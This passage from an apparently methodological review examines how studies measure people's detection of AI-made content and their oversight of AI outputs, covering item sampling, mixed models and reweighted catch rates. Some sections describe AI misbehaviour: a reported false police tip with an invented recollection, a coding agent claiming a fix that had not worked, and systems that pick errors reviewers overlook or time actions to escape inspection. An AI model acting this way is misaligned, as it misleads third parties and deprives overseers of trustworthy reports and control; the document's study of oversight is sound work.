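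Their own second study didn't produce one either. They gave 106 people 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Ten people who had no AI help also scored 73%. After their research, participants who had seen GPT-4's answer were more confident in it even when it was wrong.

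#### A meta-analysis of people working with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published from 2020 to 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse on making decisions but better on creating content. When people were better than the AI, the two together usually beat either alone, but when the AI was better, they usually did worse than the AI alone. The overall loss was not clear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

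The choice of test questions partly determines whether people, an AI or a team of both scores highest. Suppose people get 90% of contract questions and 50% of tax questions right, the AI gets 60% and 90%, and the team gets 85% and 75%. In a test with 80% contract questions, people score 82%, the AI 66% and the team 83%, so the team does best. In a test with 80% tax questions, the scores are 58%, 84% and 77%, and the AI beats the team by seven points. An average over 106 experiments therefore also depends on which questions each experiment used, and it doesn't predict the result for a workplace with a different mix.

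Researchers can make experiments more like real work by using whole cases and the mistakes the AI actually makes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who never responded. Each person reviewed 12 cases, randomly assigned from a test set of 168, either alone or with an AI that flagged possible problems. Random assignment stops anyone from picking cases that suit the AI, but the results apply to a court's full caseload only if the 168 cases resemble it.

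The scoring could also affect the comparison. Participants had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied, so slow reviewers were recorded as approving requirements they never checked. If the AI saved people time, part of any improvement in their catch rate would come from finishing the case.

### TASTE: pairs on which an expert was sure

Some outputs have no answer key, so researchers use experts' opinions instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. Their test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to say which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. They estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

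Baig and colleagues started with 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Several rounds of selection had already removed weaker proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

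A pair of proposals entered the test if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. The final pairs used only 50 of the 135 proposals.

To see what these filters do, Baig and colleagues compared researchers' preferences with those of the two colleagues who had discussed the same proposals separately. For proposals written for the same prompt, the results were:

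| Preferences included | Agreement with the other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Agreement on all the pairs was close to the 50% expected by chance, and discussion alone didn't raise it. It rose when the researchers kept only confident judgements and large differences in score. The last row is based on fewer than 20 comparisons, but agreement on pairs from different prompts rose similarly, from 64% to 79%, when the scores had to be at least two points apart.

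The 77% therefore measures how often researchers agree about pairs that one of them found easy to decide, not how well experts can judge AI-written research plans in general. The 17-point gap between people and the best model also depends on this selection. On unfiltered pairs, researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so a model could hardly have scored far below them.

Filtering out pairs on which researchers disagree removes some noise. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views on what makes research valuable. The filters also tend to remove pairs that divide researchers for these last two reasons, where a second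 opinion from an AI could be most useful.

The labels also don't show which proposal would have led to better research, since nobody carried out both. A model that spotted a flaw the confident researcher had missed would lose a point for it. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A follow-up could run some of the proposed experiments and compare the results with the preferences, but that would take months and still leave out proposals too expensive to try.

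The mix of pairs also affects the models' accuracy. They did worse on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, apparently because they favoured the one that answered it more directly. Their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid the prompt. Someone choosing between several plans for one problem would face mostly pairs of this kind, so the 60% may overstate how much the model would help.

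## How many items to use and how to analyse them

In *TASTE*, the best AI model agreed with the expert on 60% of the 92 pairs. If Baig and colleagues had drawn 92 other pairs in the same way, luck alone could have moved that score to between about 50% and 70%. Asking the model about the same pairs a thousand times would not narrow that range if its answers stayed the same. The items in studies with human participants are also a sample, as Brunswik pointed out, and a large sample of people cannot make up for a small sample of items.

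### Why more participants can't replace more items

Suppose P people each judge the same Q items, and researchers drew both at random. If they repeated the study with new people and new items, the mean accuracy would come out a little different each time. Its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

variance of mean accuracy = σ²(people)/P + σ²(items)/Q + σ²(rest)/(P × Q)

Here σ²(people) is the variance between people, some of whom are better judges than others, and σ²(items) is the variance between items, some of which are easier than others. σ²(rest) is all the remaining variance, including the effects of lucky guesses and of one person's knack for a particular item.

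Responses can vary more between items than between people. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between raters for 15%. Another 33% came from individual raters' tastes for particular faces, and the remaining 26% was error.

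This example assumes an average accuracy of 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people and 15 between items. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Subtracting the variance between people (0.01) and between items (0.0225) leaves 0.195 for σ²(rest). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the estimate's variance.

| People | Items | Margin of error | Margin if researchers ignore differences between items |
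|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | ±10.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| 500 | 10 | ±9.4 | ±1.5 |
| 5,000 | 10 | ±9.3 | ±0.5 |
| 50 | 100 | ±4.2 | ±3.0 |
| 500 | 100 | ±3.1 | ±1.0 |

With ten items, the item term alone leaves a margin of 1.96 × 15/√10, or 9.3 points, however many people take part. With 100 items, it leaves 2.9 points. Fifty people who judge 100 items therefore give a better estimate than 5,000 people who judge ten. The last column shows the margin researchers get if they consider only how much scores vary between people. With 5,000 people and ten items, they would report a margin of half a point when the real one is over nine points.

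A spread of fifteen points is plausible. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, catch rates for new versions of a single picture ranged from 42% to 83%. Pavão's pictures seem to have varied by only about 9 points after removing chance variation, but hand-picking probably made them more alike.

Frank and colleagues' survey had thousands of participants but only 16 AI-made faces. If catch rates had a standard deviation of 15 points between faces, the margin of error would be at least 7 points. Oversight studies often use even fewer items, because realistic tasks take a long time to build and judge. Dissanayake and colleagues used six coding tasks, with repair rates that ranged from 8% to 75% and were 39% overall. If the standard deviation between such tasks were 20 points, which is probably conservative given that range, the margin of error around the overall rate would be 16 points.

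The item term disappears only when a study tests every item in the target population. If a clinic uses 12 AI-written leaflets and researchers test all 12, they don't need to generalise to any others.

The same limit applies to comparisons. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two kinds of face, and differences between faces of the same kind make up 30% of the variance. Under Judd and colleagues' formula, a study with eight faces, four of each kind, would find a significant difference only about 20% of the time, even with unlimited participants. With 32 faces, the maximum is about 70%. A meta-analysis that Judd and colleagues cite found that studies in one research field averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

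### Using many items without tiring people

A study can use more items without giving each participant more work if participants judge different items. Q in the item term is then the number of different items in the whole study. Judd and colleagues compare three ways of collecting 15 responses from each of 30 people. The study has 15 items if everyone responds to the same set, 45 if three groups of ten each have their own set, and 450 if each person has a separate set.

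Kim and Kim used 140 AI-made portraits in their experiment but showed each participant only ten. With a spread of 15 points, using 140 items instead of ten reduces the item margin from 9.3 points to 2.5. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* recommends showing each participant only some of the items, because simulations suggest that detecting small effects can take more than 100 items, and long sessions tire people and may lower the quality of their answers.

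However, different files are not always different items. Simonsohn (2025), in *LinkedOut*, examines an experiment on racial discrimination in which researchers sent over 30,000 contact requests from fictitious LinkedIn profiles. They used AI to make 197 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a Black and a White version of the same young man. People accepted requests from the White profiles 3 percentage points more often. This difference varied between pairs no more than chance would predict. That surprised Simonsohn, because some of 197 men should look friendlier or more competent than others. Simonsohn then looked at the four pairs with the most extreme results and could not be confident that they showed more than one White man and one Black man. The researchers replied that they had faced constraints in generating diverse photographs, and that uniform ones had some benefits for their study.

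Detection studies that take all their pictures from one generator and a few prompts clearly run this risk. Suppose researchers make 100 images from ten prompts, and half the variance in difficulty lies between prompts. The item term is then proportional to 0.5/10 + 0.5/100 = 0.055, the same as for about 18 unrelated images, so the margin is about 7 points instead of 3. The 92 pairs in *TASTE* also overlap, since they use only 50 proposals, so the ten-point margin around the model's score is probably too small.

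### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists first argued about this problem in research on words. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. Their analyses treated words as a *fixed effect*, as though the words in the experiment were the only ones of interest. Results from such an analysis apply to new people only if they see the same words.

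Ignoring the variation between items produces false discoveries. For example, researchers might show 50 people ten pictures from each of two image generators whose pictures are equally hard to detect on average, then test the difference using only the variation between people. With the spreads in the worked example, and people who are equally good with both generators, about 45% of such studies would find a "significant" difference, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 people, about 80% would, because adding participants makes the test more likely to pick up a difference that comes from which 20 pictures the researchers happened to draw.

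Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that in extreme cases the false-positive rate can be at least ten times the intended one, whether the test is across people or across items.

Clark's remedy combined the two tests. F, a common test statistic, compares the difference between conditions with the variation around it, and a value above about 4 usually counts as significant. If F₁ is the result across people and F₂ the result across items, then

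min F′ = F₁ × F₂ ÷ (F₁ + F₂)

When the F values by participants and by items are both 6, each is significant by itself, but min F′ is only 3. So a result can pass both tests without being good evidence that the effect would hold for new people and new items together. But min F′ misses many real effects when items differ little, as Forster and Dickinson also found.

#### One item per category

In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment with a single item representing each category has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part.

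Their best example concerns child witnesses. Some studies had found that mock jurors trusted children less than adults, some found no difference, and others found the reverse. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading the same script. Wells and two colleagues then had 294 people rate the credibility of 42 witnesses: 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Ratings varied far more within age groups than between them, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Most of the earlier studies therefore could not separate the effect of age from differences between the two people they had filmed. An experiment that compares one ChatGPT poem with one human poem has the same defect.

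Psychologists easily miss the problem. Wells and Windschitl gave students and faculty a description of an invented study in which 88% of passers-by gave directions to a man and 57% to a woman. Some readers were told only that the accomplices who asked for directions were male and female, while others were given their names, Frank and Judy. Readers tended to miss the flaw unless the wording made it rather obvious that the study had compared just two individuals.

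### A model with random people and random items

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) proposed *mixed models* as a general solution. These models combine fixed effects, such as whether an item is AI-made, with random effects for things the researchers have only sampled, such as people and items.

For a detection study in which each item is either AI-made or human-made, a suitable model is

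z(chance that person i flags item j) = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + aᵢ + bᵢxⱼ + tⱼ

Here z is the same function as in the formula for d′. The value of xⱼ is +1 if item j is AI-made and −1 if it is human-made. The fixed effects β₀ and β₁ describe a typical person judging typical items, for whom d′ = 2β₁ and the response bias c = −β₀. The random effects describe departures from this:

- aᵢ is how much readier than average person i is to flag anything.
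- bᵢ is how much better or worse than average person i tells AI-made items from human-made ones.
- tⱼ is how much more suspicious item j looks than others of its kind.

The model treats each of these as a draw from a normal distribution and estimates how wide the distribution is. Its uncertainty about β₁ therefore depends on the number of items as well as the number of people. In R, a free statistics program, the lme4 package fits it with one line:

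`glmer(flag ~ x + (x | person) + (1 | item), family = binomial("probit"))`

In an oversight study, x instead indicates whether an output is faulty or sound. If several items come from the same prompt, researchers should add a random effect for prompts.

Leaving out bᵢ would treat everyone as equally good at the task. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, advise researchers to "keep it maximal" by including every random effect the design allows. Judd and colleagues broadly agree, but accept dropping some of the more complex terms if the software can't fit the full model. *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation* explains how to simulate data with known spreads and fit the model to them. This is also a practical way to choose the number of items before a study begins.

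### What a model cannot repair

Simonsohn and two colleagues think this advice addresses the wrong problem. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn complains that it offers increasingly sophisticated ways to calculate an average but little guidance on choosing the items, as if any set were a random sample. A random-effects model assumes that the items represent the population being studied, so if they don't, it gives a precise estimate for the wrong population.

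Hand-picking items can bias a result while making it look more precise. For the imaginary prompt with catch rates from 50% to 95%, keeping the hardest of every 12 images lowered the average from 72.5% to about 53.5%. Images picked this way are also very similar in difficulty, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so 100 of them have an item margin of 0.6 points, about a quarter of the 2.5 points for 100 images drawn at random.

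*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) proposes a procedure called Mix-and-Match, in which researchers divide the possible items into types and sample from each in a way that others can repeat. The procedure is meant to ensure that an effect occurs for the reason the researchers suppose. Simonsohn writes that five to ten items can be more than enough for this purpose.

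That number doesn't apply to most studies of human oversight. A researcher testing whether time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors can learn a lot from ten well-chosen errors. But ten aren't enough to support a claim that reviewers catch 60% of an assistant's errors, because that claim covers errors outside the study. Judd and colleagues are right about how many items are needed to estimate a rate, though as Simonsohn argues, using that many doesn't help if the choice of items is biased.

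#### Plotting the results item by item

A *stimulus plot* shows the result for each item, sorted from lowest to highest, beside the spread that chance alone would produce. Simonsohn used one to reanalyse an experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal a secret misdeed when it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a scenario in which a man had cut himself, deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

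In another reanalysis, effects for individual partners cancelled out in the average. The experiment had found that Black partners' adopting an expansive pose made no difference to how often people chose them for a task, with averages of 23% and 22%. But the difference was significant for about half of the partners, and one man's rate fell from 47% to 13% when he adopted the expansive pose.

Averages can hide just as much in an oversight study. If reviewers catch 50% of errors, each error may have an even chance of being caught, or reviewers may always catch the same half and miss the rest. A second, independent reviewer would raise the catch rate to 75% in the first case and add nothing in the second. The plot also shows which items nearly everyone gets "wrong", which may have a mistake in the answer key.

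### What the review of 30 studies can support

Ramos drew a 95% interval around each of 34 accuracy estimates from 30 studies, using the number of raters as the sample size. The review records the type of content, the population, the number of raters and the result of each study, but not the number of items.

An interval calculated this way treats 20 raters as 20 right-or-wrong answers, whether each rater judged one item or a hundred. This divides all three parts of the variance formula by the number of raters. The item part is then too small if there are fewer items than raters, and the σ²(rest) part is too large because averaging over many judgements should reduce it further. With ten items and the spreads used above, the interval is too wide for studies with fewer than about 88 raters and too narrow for larger ones. Twenty of the 30 studies had fewer than 88 raters, and seven had fewer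 than ten.

In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. A rater must make at least 67 judgements to score 99%, so guessing can't explain that result. Yet Ramos's method gives an interval of about 33% to 100%. For 565 raters who scored about 50%, the same method would give a margin of error of 4 points. If they had all judged the same ten items, the real margin would be about 9 points.

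The lowest and highest estimates, 28% and 100%, are both weak. The interval for the 28% runs from about 13% to 50%. The 100% comes from two poetry experts who, according to Ramos's summary, both identified "the AI-generated poem", apparently only one. Two experts and one poem are too few to support much generalisation to other experts or poems.

Ramos's report that only eight of the 34 intervals lie wholly above 50% is poor evidence that people are guessing. By this method, a study with 60% accuracy needs 97 raters before its interval excludes 50%, however many items each person judged. The comparison between types of content has the same weakness. The intervals were wholly above 50% for all three voice estimates, three of the seven image estimates and two of the 24 text estimates. But all seven studies with fewer than ten raters used text, so text was the least likely to produce a clear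 result.

Ramos also reports an average accuracy, weighted by number of raters, of 58% across seven studies of personal statements, academic manuscripts and essays. Two of these studies, which used excerpts resembling German theses and essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils, account for 69% of the weight. The average is therefore weak evidence of how accurately raters judge personal statements.

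The accuracy figures don't depend on the intervals. In 17 of the studies, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, with accuracies from 28% to 67%. In six, they concluded that people could tell the difference, with accuracies from 61% to 100%. The other seven drew no clear conclusion and reported accuracies from 54% to 78%. The review therefore supports the claims that people have done poorly in many recent tests and that results vary widely. It can't show that accuracy is generally close to chance, because nobody knows how the items in those tests relate to the AI content people meet. Ramos also searched one database, screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, and acknowledges that this may have missed studies.

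### What to report

A better synthesis would need information that many studies don't publish. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* calls the selection of items in psychology "unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible" and offers a disclosure form to change this. The choice of items can change a study's result, as it did with Köbis and Mossink's poems. *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom* (Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, 2018) used data on spoken words to show that a common method, comparing matched subsets of "low" and "high" items, can lead to wrong conclusions.

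Researchers should report how they generated the items and how many they discarded, at what stage and why. They should also give the number of items in each cell, meaning each combination of conditions that they compare. Högemann and colleagues' results for individual generators, for example, rest on only five pictures each. For the company with the AI code reviewer, a report with invented numbers could read:

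> We drew 240 code reviews at random from the 9,300 in the target population. Three experts checked each one, and we left out 18 on which they could not agree. They found mistakes in 62 of the other 222, with false complaints in 40 and overlooked bugs in 22. Each of 90 programmers judged 20 reviews, so each review received about eight judgements. The data file contains every review, the experts' findings, how many programmers saw the review, and how many flagged it.

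The counts for each item let other researchers draw a stimulus plot, fit a mixed model or reweight the results for a different mix of errors. A description of the procedure lets them repeat the study with new items, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends. Repeating it with the same items can only show that the result holds for other people.

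Researchers should also publish the items wherever privacy and security allow. Because the experimenters had posted the LinkedIn photographs, Simonsohn was able to discover that they looked alike. The photographs from the experiment on poses were not in the paper, and Simonsohn's team asked for them more than once but did not receive them, so nobody outside the original team can check why the pose helped some of the men and hurt others.

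## Estimating human supervision from the published studies

Few studies will have tested an organisation's own reviewers on its own AI's errors, so the organisation usually has to take a catch rate from another study and adjust it. It first needs to check that the study's participants did the same job as its reviewers.

### When detection is part of supervision

Recognising AI-made content matters when its credibility depends entirely on its supposed source, as with a witness statement. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but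 the website contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An officer who realised that a machine had written the tip could discard it without investigating its claims.

Detection studies also apply directly to cases like a forged photograph in court or a cloned voice that orders a payment, if the test items resemble the forgeries and readers account for how rare forgeries are.

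In most supervision, by contrast, the reviewer already knows that an AI produced the output. A programmer who flagged every AI-written code review would catch all the wrong ones but also reject all the right ones.

When people and AI both contribute, authorship can be a weak clue to which work contains errors. Suppose an office receives 500 reports written by people, 5% of them faulty, and 500 written by an AI, 10% of them faulty. Its reviewers have time to check 500. If they choose at random, they will see about half of the 75 faulty reports. If they recognise AI writing perfectly and check only the AI's reports, they will see 50 of the 75, or two thirds, but they will still have to find the fault in each one.

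A low detection score isn't evidence of poor supervision. If a model wrote faultless code in a human style, reviewers couldn't tell that a model had written it, but they would have no errors to catch.

### Reweighting a catch rate

A reader can adjust an oversight study's results by sorting the errors into types, taking the study's catch rate for each type, and weighting those rates by the mix of errors expected in use.

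Suppose researchers plant three types of error in an AI's reports: obvious slips, such as a wrong date; reasoning errors, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow; and omissions, such as a missing warning. In real use, automatic checks remove most of the slips before a person sees the report, so that person sees a different mix of errors than the study's participants did.

| Type of error | Catch rate | Share of planted errors | Share of errors in use |
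|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious slips | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Reasoning errors | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Omissions | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The study reports a catch rate of 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 70%. With the mix found in use, the same reviewers catch 0.1 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 34%, so they miss 66 of every 100 errors instead of 30.

#### Finding out the mix

The best source for the mix of error types is a random sample of outputs that experts have checked thoroughly. If they find 50 errors and half are omissions, the margin of error on that share is about 14 percentage points. Shifting 14 points from omissions to reasoning errors, or the reverse, would change the 34% estimate by about 5.5 points.

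An organisation would overestimate its catch rate if it took the mix of errors from its log of those reviewers have already found, because the log leaves out the errors they missed. Of 100 errors in use, reviewers would find 9 slips, 20 reasoning errors and 5 omissions, a catch rate of 34%. Omissions make up half of the real errors but only 15% of the log, so using the log's mix would put the catch rate at 55%.

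Dividing the log's count of each error type by its catch rate gives the true mix of 10 slips (9/0.9), 40 reasoning errors (20/0.5) and 50 omissions (5/0.1). When people rarely catch a type, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the catch rate. If reviewers catch 5% of omissions instead of 10%, the five logged omissions represent 100 in the reports.

#### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting assumes that errors of one type are equally hard to catch in the study and in use. This assumption failed badly for Venkat and Anjali's checker for database answers. The checker withheld at least 70% of every kind of planted error, so any reweighting of those kinds would give an estimate of at least 70%. However, it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

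Reweighting also assumes that reviewers at work catch errors at the same rates as study participants. It adjusts only the catch rate, so the false-alarm rate must be reweighted separately, with sound outputs sorted into types such as familiar and unusual code.

Reweighting can also make an estimate less precise. Suppose the researchers planted 100 errors in the proportions above, many people judged each one, and catch rates for errors of the same type have a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin is about 3 points around the original 70% and about 5 points around the 34%, because only ten omissions now make up half the weight of the second figure. Researchers who know the likely mix of errors in advance can avoid this by planting more of those that matter most in use.

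#### Bounds when the mix is unknown

If nobody knows the mix, the overall catch rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest rates for a single type, here 10% and 90%. Even rough knowledge narrows this range. If omissions make up 30% to 60% of the errors and slips at most 20%, the catch rate must lie between 26% and 46%:

- The lowest value comes from 60% omissions and 40% reasoning errors: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26%.
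- The highest comes from 30% omissions, 50% reasoning errors and 20% slips: 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 46%.

The published audits of AI medical scribes give a wider range of estimates, because omissions made up from 23% to 86% of errors. If clinicians caught 60% of false statements and 10% of omissions (invented rates), they would catch 48% of all errors at the lowest share of omissions and 17% at the highest.

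Untested types of error widen the range further. If a fifth of the errors in actual use are of a new type, and reviewers catch 34% of the rest, they catch between 27% of all errors (if they miss every error of the new type) and 47% (if they catch every one). An honest estimate gives both ends of this range. The midpoint is no more likely than other values without separate evidence for it.

### Which way each choice moves the result

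Many studies don't publish their catch rates by type, so readers can't reweight them. Readers can still work out whether the headline figure is probably too high or too low. In the table, "too high" means the study overstates how well people oversee AI outputs in actual use.

| Choice in the study | Likely bias | When the direction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an old model | Too high for newer models | Too low if people have since learned the new model's style |
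| Testing one convenient model | Either direction | No bias if the conclusion covers only that model |
| Hand-picking convincing outputs | Too low | Too high if the picker's taste differs from the participants'; no bias if a forger would pick as carefully |
| Keeping items that pilot raters missed | Too low | Too high if the items are ones that a model failed and people find easy |
| Leaving out errors that are disputed or hard to verify | Too high | No bias if the disputed items were sound all along |
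| Comparing AI text with rough human writing | Too low | Too high if participants expect AI to write fluently |
| Making half the items faulty or AI-made | Too high | Too low in some sorting tasks without feedback |
| Warning participants and giving them plenty of time | Too high | Too low if they lack files or tools that reviewers normally use |
| Planting familiar kinds of error | Too high | Too low if the people planting them try hard to hide them |
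| Using errors that somebody has noticed | Too high | Too low if they came to light only after a reviewer had approved them |
| Taking errors from a model before training on human approval | Too high | Smaller bias if the training rewards correctness instead |
| Asking only questions that non-experts get wrong | AI assistance looks too useful | No bias if people will use it only for such questions |
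| Making the AI wrong half the time | Trusting the AI looks too harmful | No bias if the AI is wrong that often in use |
| Using few items | Either direction, with a margin of error that is often too narrow | No sampling error from items if the study includes every item in the population |

Counting the rows on each side won't give the net bias, because one choice can matter far more than another. But the table is useful when every likely bias in a study points the same way. Suppose warned, well-rested participants with unlimited time look for familiar planted errors in a set where half the items are faulty, and catch 40% of the errors. Reviewers at work will probably catch fewer. If the biases point in different directions, the study's catch rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

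### Three claims that need different items

"People can supervise this system" might mean that reviewers catch most of its errors, that they catch the rare error that would do serious harm, or that they would notice if the system tried to get bad work past them. A single set of test items can't support all three claims.

For errors in general, researchers need a random sample from ordinary use, or a reweighted catch rate. In the example, that rate is 34%.

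A random sample of outputs will usually contain too few rare, severe errors to show how often reviewers miss them. If one output in 10,000 would delete customers' data, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one such error. Researchers therefore have to collect severe errors from past incidents or plant them. To conclude with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of severe errors, a study needs at least 59 of them, each drawn at random from those that occur and judged by a different reviewer, and the reviewers must catch all 59. If one reviewer misses an error, the study needs 93. Errors that are planted or taken from past incidents are not a random draw, so the real uncertainty is larger.

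A system that selects its output to pass review would avoid errors that people notice. In the example, it would rely on omissions, which reviewers catch only 10% of the time, so the 34% average would greatly overstate how often they catch its errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that an agent could also choose its timing and explanations if it can predict what a person is unlikely to inspect.

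To imitate an AI system whose errors tend to escape reviewers, researchers can use adversarial selection, in which a team or another AI searches for errors that reviewers miss. This is relevant even if the system doesn't intend to deceive, because training on human approval can select for errors that people overlook.

A low catch rate may still be enough if one catch ends the attempts, unless the first success does the damage. A system that tries ten times to pass off bad work, with a 10% chance of being caught each time, will be caught at least once 65% of the time if the attempts are independent.

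#### When every output looks right on its own

A catch rate measured on single outputs can also miss errors people make when combining outputs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses safety assessments that draw on many pieces of AI-generated research. Even if each piece is correct within its stated uncertainty, people can get the overall assessment badly wrong by misjudging how much those uncertainties depend on one another.

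Suppose five experiments all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. The paper argues that AI research is especially prone to shared flaws, because agents may share training data, training methods and the numerical weights that determine their behaviour. To test whether people notice shared flaws, researchers would have to use the whole assessment as a single test item.

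### People supervising agents at work

Most oversight studies show people a finished output, but AI agents also run commands, send messages and change files. For these, as *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) puts the problem, a person has to be able to see, stop and undo an action already under way. The share of harmful actions that supervision prevents is therefore

share prevented = share shown to a person × catch rate × share stopped in time

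If an agent asks for approval before 60% of its harmful actions, and the person recognises half of those as harmful and stops 80% of the ones they recognise, then supervision prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of the harmful actions. A study of finished outputs measures at most the recognition rate, which is 50% in this example.

#### Do reviewers get worse with practice?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. Users have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention, a problem called *approval fatigue*. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills may decline. In one study cited in the paper, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

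If this is right, a short experiment with fresh participants will overestimate how well people supervise an agent after months of use. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new data. It relies on research into older kinds of automation, people's own accounts of losing focus, and studies of related tasks, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. None of this measures how far a professional reviewer's catch rate falls.

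Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions demands more of the user's attention than evaluating search results. This is a good reason not to assume that adaptation will solve the problem. But reviewers may learn which mistakes a particular agent tends to make, and that could raise their catch rate. Testing the same reviewers after a day, a month and a year would show which effect is stronger.

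An organisation could collect such data by following one of their suggestions, which is to plant known errors, called *canaries*, in an agent's ordinary work and record whether reviewers notice them. Suppose reviewers rejected 20% of an agent's work in January and 10% in June. The agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have become careless. If they caught 60% of the canaries in both months, the agent is more likely to have improved. If their catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, they are probably paying less attention. Like other planted errors, canaries are better for tracking such changes than for estimating how many natural errors reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

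#### How often people correct or reject agents

Records of real sessions avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects conversations between programmers and coding agents and sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. In one example, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. In another, the user asked for a change to a help file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request.

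*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which itself analyses 20,574 sessions, cites a result from that collection that only 44% of the code agents wrote across 6,000 sessions survived into the final saved version. The other 56% may have been dropped because users changed their plans or the agent replaced its own first draft, rather than because people caught errors. The 44% that survived may also contain errors that nobody noticed.

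Rejections have many causes too. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines why developers reject agents' proposed repairs to shared code. Relevance problems were the most common reason, ahead of faulty implementation. Developers who reject a sound repair because nobody needs it are supervising the agent even though they haven't caught a bug.

Even an exact rejection rate therefore says little about the catch rate. Two teams could reject the same share of outputs for very different reasons:

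| | Faulty outputs | Catch rate | Sound outputs rejected | All outputs rejected | Faulty outputs accepted, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 16 |
| Team B | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 7 |

Team A's reviewers catch twice the share of faulty outputs that the other team's reviewers do, but they also miss more faulty outputs because their agent produces four times as many. To tell the teams apart, someone has to check random samples of both the accepted and the rejected outputs. For every 100 outputs from Team A, a perfect check would find 24 faulty ones among the rejected and 16 among the accepted, so the catch rate is 24/40, or 60%.

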